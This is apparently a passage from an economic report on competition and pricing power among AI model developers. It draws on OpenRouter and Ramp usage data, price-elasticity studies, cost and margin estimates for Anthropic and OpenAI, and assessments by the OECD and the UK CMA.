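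Demirer and colleagues could count the firms that used each model on Azure. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using the two models that had been most popular fell steeply. Given what Azure sold, those were almost certainly older OpenAI models, so this launch followed the same pattern as the Sonnet launches.

### Turnover among leading models

The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of use. In September the same ten had about 30 percent, and in February none of them existed.

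Much of this turnover was between models from the same company. In programming, for example, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5. But companies also overtook one another. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent in early 2025, Google's rose to just above 40 percent by midyear, and xAI later took the lead with Grok Code Fast 1.

xAI's rise might seem to contradict the finding that other models' use did not fall when Grok arrived. The two are compatible because the total was growing. If a developer's use stays at 40 units while the total grows from 100 to 160, its share falls from 40 to 25 percent although no customer has left.

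Frequent changes of leader are good evidence that developers compete on quality, but weaker evidence that they compete on price, because a company with the best model for only three months could still charge a high price during those months.

The best model also depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of all percentage shares and equals 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. The index was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, but much lower for all uses combined. A customer choosing a model for one task may therefore have fewer good alternatives than the overall shares suggest.

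### Businesses that use several models

Using several providers' models at once, or multihoming, could make switching easier, because a business that has already connected its software to two developers' models can quickly move work between them.

In mid-2023 about a quarter of the firms on Azure used more than one model in a given month, and two years later about half did. But at most of these firms a single model accounted for over 90 percent of usage, though at a substantial minority a second model accounted for at least 15 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were trying out other models rather than relying on several.

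These figures count the models a firm used, regardless of which company developed them. A firm that used two OpenAI models counts as multihoming, but one that used OpenAI on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud does not. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how many businesses could easily move between OpenAI and Anthropic.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 percent of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 56.8 percent paid for AI of any kind. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares add up to 85.4 percent, which exceeds the share paying for any AI by 28.6 percentage points, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses must have paid both. That is at least 64 percent of Anthropic's customers in the sample and 70 percent of OpenAI's. A year earlier, only 14.3 percent of businesses paid Anthropic, according to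 Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*.

A business that pays both Anthropic and OpenAI may use their products for different work. It might have a large Claude contract for its programmers and a few ChatGPT subscriptions for its marketing team. If it chose each product because it suits the job better, it might not move any work from one to the other after a moderate price rise.

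### An elasticity measured between hosts

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how much use changes with price. Using daily token counts for each open-weight model at each host, they regressed the logarithm of tokens on the logarithm of price, controlling for speed, delay and the maximum length of text. The coefficient on price is therefore an elasticity. The results depend on which prices they compare.

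| What the regression holds fixed | Price elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each date, and each host's usual position for that model | −1.11 | 0.22 |

Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate of the price elasticity is −1.11. If one host raises its price for a model by 1 percent and other hosts of that model do not, use of the model through that host falls by about 1.1 percent. The standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.7 to −1.5.

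This estimate contains no information about switching between rival models. The regression compares hosts of the same model on the same date, so it removes every change in the model's total use. Suppose all the hosts of a DeepSeek model raised prices by 10 percent and half its users switched to Qwen. If the remaining users were divided among the hosts as before, the regression would show no effect.

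It also leaves out closed models, because their hosts all charge nearly the same price. The paper therefore gives no price elasticity for Claude, GPT or Gemini. The estimate of −0.55 uses price differences between models, but only open-weight ones, and it mixes the effect of price with that of quality.

Even as a measure of competition between hosts, −1.11 looks too close to zero. The hosts sell the same model, and OpenRouter's software can choose between them automatically, partly by price, so a small price difference should move a lot of use. If each host set its most profitable price, an elasticity of 1.11 would imply a margin of 1/1.11, or 90 percent, which is hard to believe when more than 20 hosts sell some models. The estimate may miss part of the effect because customers react slowly to daily price changes or because hosts raise prices when demand is strong. Demirer and colleagues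 call their estimates preliminary and acknowledge that they could not fully solve the second problem.

### Why price differences between models mislead

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz studied over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use. They had records of each request, but not its text, and compared each model's use with its effective price after discounts for cached text. A model with a 10 percent lower price was used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more.

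If this were a demand elasticity, it would be about 0.06, and developers would have enormous market power. Any of them could raise its price by 10 percent, lose less than 1 percent of its use and increase its revenue by about 9 percent. The price cuts of 2026 would then have been mistakes that lost developers a lot of revenue.

But the comparison is between models of different quality. Suppose a weak model costs $1 and customers use 100 units of it, while a strong model costs $4 and customers still use 92 units because it is better. Comparing the two gives an elasticity of 0.06. If the true own-price elasticity of each model is 2, a 10 percent cut in the strong model's price would raise its use by about 23 percent, not the 0.6 percent this comparison implies.

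Demirer and colleagues' regressions have the same problem on a smaller scale. Their elasticity estimate rose from 0.55 to 1.08 when they compared prices for the same model.

The study's usage shares are more informative. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of all open-weight use on OpenRouter. A year later, no open-weight model had more than about a quarter of that use, and newcomers such as MiniMax had gained substantial use within months. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that customers can switch easily. New customers could explain part of the change, but open-weight developers evidently had little protection from competition with one another.

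Open-weight models as a group took less usage from closed models. They averaged about 27 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens over the year, even though they were much cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark score.

### A student's model of switching between groups

Lisk, a New York University student, made the most direct attempt to measure substitution between different developers' models. His paper, supervised by Felix Montag, covers 53 models from 11 developers on OpenRouter between August 2025 and February 2026.

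His main difficulty was that prices hardly changed. Only 0.02 percent of the variation in price came from changes in the same model's price over time. He therefore combined the models into 20 products, each made up of one developer's models in one tier (flagship, balanced or value). Changes in a product's price over time then accounted for 23 percent of the variation.

But some of those changes come from customers switching models, not from developers changing prices. Suppose a developer's flagship tier contains one model at $5 and another at $15, and customers use them equally, so the average price is $10. If customers switch until the cheaper model has 80 percent of the use, the average falls to $7 although neither price has changed.

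Lisk tried to correct for this by predicting prices from the number and quality of competing products, and from the quality of the developer's other products. The correction works only if these factors have no direct effect on demand for the product. This is doubtful for the developer's other products, because one excellent model may attract customers to the developer's others.

He then estimated a nested logit model, a standard demand model that sorts products into groups and allows customers to switch more readily within a group than between groups. His groups were open-weight and closed models. When one product's price rose by 1 percent, use of another product in the same group rose by 0.126 percent on average, and use of a product in the other group rose by 0.008 percent. The first of these cross-price elasticities was about 15 times the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from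 10 to 49.

Lisk's estimates imply that if a closed product with a tenth of OpenRouter's use raised its price, about 85 percent of the sales it lost would go to other closed products, including the same developer's. About 3 percent would go to open-weight products, and the rest would leave OpenRouter.

This suggests that closed models constrain one another much more than open-weight models constrain them. However, the model cannot tell which closed models are the closest rivals. If *s* is the market share of the product whose price rises, and *g* is its share of its own group, the standard formulas with Lisk's estimates give these cross-price elasticities:

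- 0.211 × *s* for a product in the other group
- 0.211 × (*s* + 3.54 × *g*) for a product in the same group

Neither formula depends on which product gains the customers. If OpenAI raises the price of its flagships, the model predicts the same percentage gain for Anthropic's flagships as for Google's cheapest tier. Lisk's paper therefore cannot show whether OpenAI and Anthropic are especially close competitors.

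Lisk's average own-price elasticity is −0.78. An elasticity below 1 in size means a developer could immediately increase its profit by raising its price. Lisk suggests that developers may be keeping prices low to attract customers who will later find it hard to leave. If so, the main danger is the reverse of the Cellophane fallacy.

The figure is too uncertain to establish this because it depends on how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter, which Lisk had to assume. He set it equal to the use on OpenRouter. Assuming half as much changed the elasticity to −1.10, and assuming twice as much made it positive, which would mean that customers buy more when the price rises. The gap between switching within groups and switching between groups was similar with the smaller outside market but became unstable with a much larger one.

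### Customers and spending after the 2026 price cuts

Lisk's data end before the price cuts of summer 2026, but Ramp's continue through them. Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 US companies, though technology firms are overrepresented and many large enterprises are missing, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

The table shows the percentage of businesses that paid each company for subscriptions or tokens. The July figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and the August figures from *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The September figures follow from the monthly changes Kharazian reported for October.

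| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 43.5 | 39.7 | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8 | 39.8 | 4.0 |
| September | 43.7 | 40.6 | 3.1 |
| October | 44.8 | 40.6 | 4.2 |

OpenAI cut its prices more than Anthropic did, but by this measure it did not catch up. Its share rose by 0.8 points in September, although its largest cut that month came on the 22nd. In October, the first full month after that cut, OpenAI's share did not change and Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points.

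In August, Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) nevertheless described OpenAI as gaining, as did Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) in October. According to Сизов, OpenAI's business with Ramp's customers was growing faster than Anthropic's during the third quarter. This can happen while Anthropic's lead in customer numbers grows, because a business that doubles its spending still counts as one customer. Customer numbers in Ramp's sample are an especially poor guide to revenue, because 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the sample.

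In October, spending on tokens rose by 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. In November, it fell by 6.2 percent at OpenAI and rose by 5.5 percent at Anthropic, according to Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*. Over the two months, spending fell by about 4 percent at OpenAI and rose by about 6 percent at Anthropic.

The change in spending doesn't show that customers left OpenAI for Anthropic, because spending is price multiplied by volume and the two companies' prices fell by different amounts. If the average price fell by 30 percent at OpenAI and 10 percent at Anthropic over those months, OpenAI's volume would have risen by 37 percent and Anthropic's by 18 percent. OpenAI would have gained use while losing revenue. We would need each company's token volumes to tell whether use of OpenAI's models rose or fell.

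Kharazian reported in November that the average price per million tokens across the whole market had fallen by 21 percent in a month. Total AI spending rose by 1.65 percent in October. If the two figures cover the same purchases, token use rose by about 29 percent, which seems to imply an elasticity of about 1.1. But use was already growing before the price cuts, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

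The average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models. It dropped 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, presented this fall as a threat to the case for building more AI infrastructure. If half of all tokens had initially cost $1.80 and the other half $0.50, the average would have fallen by the same amount without any price cuts once the $1.80 share dropped to 14 percent of all tokens. In reality, developers cut prices and customers also changed models.

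### Price or quality

The July price cuts offer the cleanest comparison because OpenAI made two existing models cheaper without replacing them. In August, OpenAI's share of businesses rose by 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for Anthropic. But lower token prices mostly affect how much existing customers use, which the share of businesses does not measure.

According to Ramp, the growth in volume that summer came from relatively cheap models such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all their staff. This is evidence that customers respond to price, but a company that replaces Opus with Sonnet is still Anthropic's customer.

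The slow start of Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, is also ambiguous. In its first month, it accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol, at half the price, accounted for 25 percent of those they bought from OpenAI. Ramp concluded that Fable had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for better performance. But many of the customers who declined Fable may have chosen Opus, in which case Anthropic's own cheaper model was limiting Fable's price. Sol may have won others on quality as well as price. Kharazian praised Sol on X in August and blamed Fable's disappointing start on its price and on a requirement to store customers' data, according to Сизов.

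In September, OpenAI and Anthropic replaced GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, changing price and quality at the same time. Frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7 to 69.5 percent in October even though several had just become cheaper, so customers must have used considerably more of them. Lower prices and better models could each explain the increase in use.

The largest shift in Ramp's data came before the summer price cuts. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's share of businesses rose from 14.3 to 34.4 percent, while OpenAI's fell from 35.8 to 32.3 percent, according to Ramp's earlier figures and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Okta, which manages employees' logins, found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business accounts in March. Customers can evidently switch suppliers on a large scale without a price war. However, Anthropic had cut the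 price of Opus by two thirds in November 2025, so quality may not have been the only reason they switched.

Negotiated discounts make price even harder to separate from quality. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic refused to be flexible on discounts for large customers that had used up their prepaid tokens, which gave OpenAI a chance to offer better terms. If some customers switched for this reason, they were responding to unpublished prices.

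### Open-weight models with few customers

Open-weight models accounted for about 1 percent of business spending in Ramp's data, excluding models that companies run themselves. Kharazian nevertheless argues that open-weight models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, much as a low-cost airline with few passengers can hold down fares on a route.

This is compatible with Lisk's finding that few customers switch between open-weight and closed models. If OpenAI keeps its prices just low enough to stop customers from leaving for DeepSeek, few will switch, and DeepSeek's share will stay small. DeepSeek's share would also be small if customers had no interest in its models. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what customers would do if closed models cost substantially more.

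According to Kharazian, American developers responded to cheap Chinese models by offering strong models at low prices. Before the summer price cuts, he noted in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that demand for cheaper models was not visibly reducing the number of businesses that paid OpenAI or Anthropic. He thought this helped explain why the two companies had not cut prices broadly. Both later made broad cuts, even though first-time buyers were still choosing American developers. They may have been trying to prevent future losses, but the cuts had other possible causes.

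### Unusual customers and current prices

OpenRouter's customers can change models without connecting their software to a new company, so they probably switch more readily than most businesses. A typical business would have to retest its prompts, and perhaps renegotiate a contract, before leaving a developer. Only 6.4 percent of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used services like OpenRouter in August 2026. Strong substitution on OpenRouter would therefore be poor evidence about other customers, but weak substitution there is better evidence, provided the estimates are accurate.

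All these records also describe behaviour at the prices customers faced. Suppose Lisk's elasticity of 0.78 were right and demand followed a straight line. The elasticity would rise to 1.32 if the developer raised its price by 30 percent, and fall to 0.28 if it halved the price. An analyst who measured demand after the 2026 price cuts could therefore conclude that customers had become loyal, when only the price had changed.

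## Costs, margins and profits as evidence of pricing power

Evidence of switching means little unless we know how current prices compare with competitive ones. Economists could compare du Pont's return on cellophane with its return on rayon, but AI developers have no comparable second product. An analyst therefore has to estimate the competitive price from the marginal cost of serving a request, the long-run average cost including training, or the price that competing hosts charge for open-weight models.

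### Serving costs and training costs

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, write a developer's computing cost in dollars as

(6*nd* + 2*nt*) / *E*

where *n* is the number of parameters in the model, *d* is the number of tokens in its training data, *t* is the number of tokens it sells and *E* is the number of calculations a dollar buys. Each extra token sold costs 2*n*/*E*. The training cost, 6*nd*/*E*, is the same however many tokens the developer sells.

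If the price equals marginal cost, revenue covers serving the model but leaves nothing for training, so nobody who expected that price would train one. Each sale below marginal cost loses money, and the price under lasting competition would have to be above marginal cost to cover training as well.

Dividing the total by *t* gives the average cost per token:

(2*n*/*E*) × (1 + 3*d*/*t*)

If a developer sells three times as many tokens from a model as the model's training data contained, the average cost per token is twice the marginal cost. At 30 times, the average cost is 10 percent above the marginal cost.

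Average cost is the better benchmark in principle, because new firms have a reason to enter as long as the price exceeds it. But a model's average cost depends on how much customers use it, which depends on its price and on how long they keep using it. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually stays in the lead for only a few months. The formula also leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and a developer has to decide how much of its research costs to assign to each model.

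Du estimates that a 1 percent higher training cost goes with a 0.43 percent higher price, so a model that cost twice as much to train would sell for about 35 percent more. Money already spent on training does not change which price is most profitable, so this pattern may not mean that developers are recovering their training costs. Models that cost more to train also tend to be better and cost more to run, which could explain the pattern equally well.

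Even the cost of serving a model is hard to estimate. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that the same hardware cost 17.5 times as much per token when it received one request a second as when it was fully loaded. A busy server handles many requests at once, which spreads its rent over more tokens.

Long contracts for computing capacity widen the range further. Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, according to the investor-research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If demand fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for idle machines, and serving another request would add little to its costs. A very low price would then be better than no sale, although it could never cover the cost of the capacity.

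### What competing hosts charge

Hosts of an open-weight model pay nothing for its training, so competition among them should push the price towards the cost of serving. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, use this to estimate marginal cost without any company's accounts. They collected daily prices on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and took the lowest price above zero that any host charged for each model. DeepSeek-V3 had 16 hosts, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Weighted by use, the average price per million input tokens that summer was $0.23 for open-weight models and $1.86 for closed models.

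Nagle and Yue also found that open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, as we would expect if competition pushes prices down to cost. This evidence is weak, because the correlation of −0.23 means the number of hosts accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the logarithm of price, and because models that are cheap to run may attract more hosts.

The lowest price could be too low a benchmark if the host charging it provides a worse service. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, a short analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that prices for the same model often differed tenfold between hosts. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested hosts of six open-weight models and found that the more expensive hosts were consistently faster but not reliably more accurate. One host's version of a model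 performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that each host's version should count as a separate service.

Even the lowest price could be above the competitive level. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* quotes figures that DeepSeek published for its servers when it was among the cheapest sellers of its own models. At full list price, a day's use would have brought in $562,027, with a profit of 545 percent of cost, which implies a cost of about $87,000, or 16 cents per dollar of revenue. DeepSeek's real margin was smaller, because the calculation left out discounts and priced all use at the rate of its more expensive model. But even a much smaller margin would mean that competition had not brought the price down to cost.

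Even an exact cost estimate for an open-weight model would not give the cost of serving Claude or GPT. Nagle and Yue conclude that differences in marginal cost alone cannot explain the price gap between closed and open-weight models, but they have no cost data for closed models, which may be much larger than open-weight ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its hosts' prices would be a fairer comparison for a closed flagship model than the average open-weight price.

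A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose a closed model sells for $1.86 and costs 46 cents to serve, twice the average open-weight price. Hao and Merrill's formula then gives these average costs:

| Tokens sold for each token of training data | Average cost | Share of price left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.84 | 1% |
| 3 | $0.92 | 51% |
| 30 | $0.51 | 73% |

The same price could leave the developer with almost no profit or be more than three times its average cost.

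### Pricing power or quality that benchmarks miss

In Nagle and Yue's data, the average price of open-weight models was 87 percent below that of closed models, but the open-weight models scored about 90 percent as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Demirer and colleagues compared models with the same score on an index of eight benchmarks, adjusted for the developer, the model's age and the length of text it could handle, and also found a gap of 87 percent. Their standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 67 to 94 percent.

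Despite this discount, open-weight models had less than 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens for most of 2025. Nagle and Yue put their average share at 21 percent of tokens and 4 percent of revenue. Demirer and colleagues describe the share as consistently below 30 percent, although their own series rises from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August before falling back. By June 2026, Chinese open-weight developers accounted for more than half of use on OpenRouter, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). The price gap has not closed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) quotes a developer who estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek.

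In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both GPQA and a coding test, and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1. But customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue calculate that if all customers who could have switched to a better and cheaper open-weight model had done so, average prices on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70 percent.

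Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that closed developers have pricing power for critical work. Several of Nagle and Yue's possible explanations support this view. If customers stay because switching is costly, they trust a familiar brand or they don't know about the alternatives, a developer can charge more without offering anything better.

Customers may instead be paying for quality that benchmarks miss. A model can do well on exam questions and still fail at a long task, and a business may value reliability, support or data protection. Another of Nagle and Yue's results fits this explanation. If open-weight models had not existed, replacing them with the cheapest closed models of equal quality would have raised total spending on OpenRouter by only 1 to 3.5 percent, because some closed models, such as Google's Flash Lite, were already cheap. Many customers therefore passed over cheap closed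 models as well as cheap open-weight ones, and distrust of open-weight models cannot explain why they passed over the closed ones.

Better quality does not rule out pricing power, because a developer may charge much more for an improvement than it cost to produce. Separating the two requires evidence about both customers and costs. If customers prefer the closed model in blind tests on their own work, its quality advantage is real. If its price also matches average cost, the premium only covers the cost of that quality. If the price is well above average cost, competition should shrink the premium once a second developer reaches the same quality, and a premium that lasted would point to market power.

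Some of the customers' reasons can already be tested. The American host Fireworks offers Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data. If businesses that avoided Chinese models over data protection switch to this service, that concern explains part of the premium, and if they don't, something else must explain it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its filing for a share sale (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI told investors that it had lost $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion (reported in Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI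 Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), on revenue of about $10 billion.

Those two losses are not comparable. OpenAI's is an adjusted figure that excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's adjusted figure, which excludes share-based pay and about $2 billion for matching donations, is a profit of 15 percent of revenue, compared with OpenAI's adjusted loss of 109 percent.

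Anthropic also reports the full value of sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI reports only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and the developer spends $40 on serving the model. The developer earns $40 either way, but its margin is 40 percent if it reports $100 of revenue and 50 percent if it reports $80.

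Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter is almost no evidence about its prices, because nearly all of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and other financing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the same point about the first half of the year, when Anthropic reported a huge loss but had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

Gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of supplying customers, would be better evidence. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, but cautions that this does not establish a gross margin because the spending covers more than serving customers. On these figures, at least 42 percent of revenue remained after the computing costs of serving customers.

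Other estimates vary widely. Before the filing, the data firm PitchBook (2026) put the gross margin for the second quarter at about 44 percent. After it, Palazzolo drew attention to a margin of 85 percent in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Anthropic spent well over 15 percent of its revenue on computing in every quarter of 2026, so the 85 percent figure must exclude most of that spending, presumably the part for training and research. If a firm sets its most profitable price, a margin of 85 percent implies an own-price elasticity of about 1.2 and a margin of 44 percent implies 2.3, so the choice of definition could make Anthropic's customers look half as sensitive to price.

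OpenAI's accounts may overstate the cost of running its models. About 81 percent of its cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Microsoft may have earned a margin on that computing. If so, OpenAI could look unprofitable while customers paid well above cost, with the difference going to Microsoft.

### Why losses and margins can both mislead

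The monopolist in the earlier example earns 1,600 by charging 60 for a product that costs 20 to make. If it spends 2,000 on developing its next product, it reports a loss of 400, but its customers still pay three times what the current product costs to make. OpenAI's loss also includes spending on future models, so it does not show that today's prices are competitive.

If the firm must also spend 1,600 each period to keep its product good enough to sell, its margin is still two thirds of the price, but it makes no profit. A newcomer with the same costs would have no reason to enter. A high gross margin is normal in a business with large fixed costs.

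Large training budgets don't prove that a developer faces strong rivals, either. Developers may be competing away their margins by training better models, in which case customers gain through quality, but a monopolist might also invest heavily. Hao and Merrill, who assume a monopoly, find that recent training budgets exceed the most profitable level under their default assumption, but would maximize profit if customers' willingness to pay rose almost in proportion to quality.

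Accounts for each generation of models would be more informative because they would show whether a model's sales, after serving costs, covered the cost of its training and a fair share of the research behind it. If one generation after another earned several times that amount and no new developer caught up, the case for market power would resemble the one based on du Pont's profits. A single profitable generation could reflect luck or a reward for risk. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, expects developers to end up as low-margin suppliers of a commodity. If so, any high margins today would be temporary.

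### Some prices below cost, others above it

Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that many observers at the time thought prices barely covered the cost of serving the models. They compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost. They also noted signs of prices below cost, but warned that this is hard to establish in a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand.

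In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing for each dollar of revenue, so it was unclear whether its prices covered the cost of serving its models. In the same months of 2026, it spent 57 cents. Its prices now exceed the computing cost of serving on average, so the reverse of the Cellophane fallacy, which arises when prices are below cost, is less of a risk for Anthropic's business as a whole.

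The average may conceal large differences between products. Subscriptions brought in 21 percent of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, and usage-based charges brought in the rest. Suppose serving all customers costs 40 percent of revenue, but heavy users push the cost of serving subscribers to 120 percent of their fees. The company would then lose money on subscriptions, while serving the other customers would cost only 19 percent of what they pay, a margin of 81 percent.

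OpenAI's average is even less informative. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week and just over 100 million pay, so roughly nine in ten use it free or with advertising. The cost of serving these users adds to OpenAI's loss but is not evidence that it sells API tokens below cost.

The best available clue to what an individual model costs to serve is the price that hosts charge for open-weight models. GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents for input, compared with 15 cents off-peak for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. If DeepSeek's margin is similar to the one it reported for its earlier models, OpenAI could serve a similar model at Luna's lower price and still make money. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Luna for input. It would have to be extraordinarily expensive to run for that price to be close to the cost of serving, though the price also has to help pay for training.

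Switching at today's prices may therefore understate how good the alternatives to a Claude subscription are and overstate how good the alternatives to Fable are.

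## How public bodies have judged competition among AI developers

Competition authorities and courts have relied mostly on list prices, benchmark scores and records of who has invested in whom to assess AI developers, although they can make companies hand over the cost and customer records that outsiders lack. They have usually studied who can enter the business, and rarely how many customers a developer would lose by raising its prices.

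### The OECD's price index

In June 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on economic policy, published *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a short assessment that includes a quality-adjusted price index for language models. The index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about once a year. Prices fell for every kind of use, including coding.

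The index can fall even if no developer changes a price, because releasing a better model at the old price also lowers it. The index also does not distinguish lower costs from lower margins. A monopolist whose costs fall can cut its price steeply and keep the same margin, like the maker of the heart drug in the earlier example.

The OECD also cautions that AI agents use far more tokens per task than simpler tools. If a task uses ten times as many tokens as before, it costs twice as much even after the price per token falls by 80 percent.

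### Who is on the frontier

The OECD also tracks the "AI Economic Frontier", the cheapest model available each month at each level of quality. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and they typically stayed there for only a few months. The OECD inferred that leading firms face strong pressure from the steady arrival of better models, even though it calls the market highly oligopolistic (dominated by a few firms). It did not measure substitution, and it notes that even market shares are hard to obtain.

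The number of developers on the frontier can differ from the number of close rivals. Suppose four developers each sell one model:

| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $10.00 | Yes |
| B | 70 | $2.00 | Yes |
| C | 70 | $2.10 | No |
| D | 40 | $0.20 | Yes |

C is not on the frontier, but competition from it may be why B charges only $2. A and D are both on the frontier, though few customers would find it hard to choose between them. If C went out of business, B would lose its closest competitor, but the number of developers on the frontier would still be three.

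Rapid turnover is better evidence than the number of developers, because it is hard to reconcile with a secure monopoly. Du Pont had only one American rival in cellophane throughout the 1930s and 1940s. By contrast, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Some newcomers, both American and Chinese, reached the frontier.

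Evidence of successful entry also avoids the Cellophane fallacy, because it does not depend on what customers do at today's price. High prices may have attracted the new developers, as high returns attracted firms to rayon, but rayon became much less profitable once those firms entered. A developer that expects to lose its lead within months also has a strong reason to keep improving its models.

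However, a developer can lose its place on the frontier without losing its customers, as Nagle and Yue's comparison of GPT-4.1 with the cheaper Qwen3 235B suggests. A firm can also charge a high price during a brief lead.

Entry could become harder, too. The OECD reports that Nvidia had 90 percent of the 2023 market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Many of the leading firms sell both computing and AI models, so they could favour their own models or bundle them with other products.

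A cloud company could raise the price of computing by 20 percent for a developer that competes with it. If the developer spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the first nine months of 2026, the increase would cost it about 11 cents per dollar of revenue. The developer's prices might not change for some time, but it would have less to spend on its next model.

The OECD expects such risks to grow, but says that whether concentration harms competition also depends on how firms behave. Its figures are good evidence that, up to April 2026, no developer could count on keeping the best combination of quality and list price, but they are compatible with both high and low margins.

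### Earlier reports by competition authorities

Concern about chips, cloud computing and partnerships goes back several years. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its first report on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products, in September 2023. Drawing on information from developers and other companies, the CMA thought competition could remain strong if developers kept their access to data, computing and capital. It also proposed principles such as choice and fair dealing.

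The CMA was more worried by April 2024, when it published an update identifying more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It inferred that companies already strong in chips, cloud computing or consumer products could use these ties to protect their positions. Neither report estimated how customers would divide between rival models after a price rise. A list of partnerships shows which developers depend on which suppliers, but a developer can depend on one cloud company and still compete hard for customers.

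In September 2024 the CMA looked more directly at competing products when it reviewed Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a small chatbot developer. It considered how far the two companies overlapped in consumer chatbots and foundation models, and cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. As in any merger review, the CMA asked whether customers would lose a useful rival, which it could answer without deciding whether existing prices were competitive.

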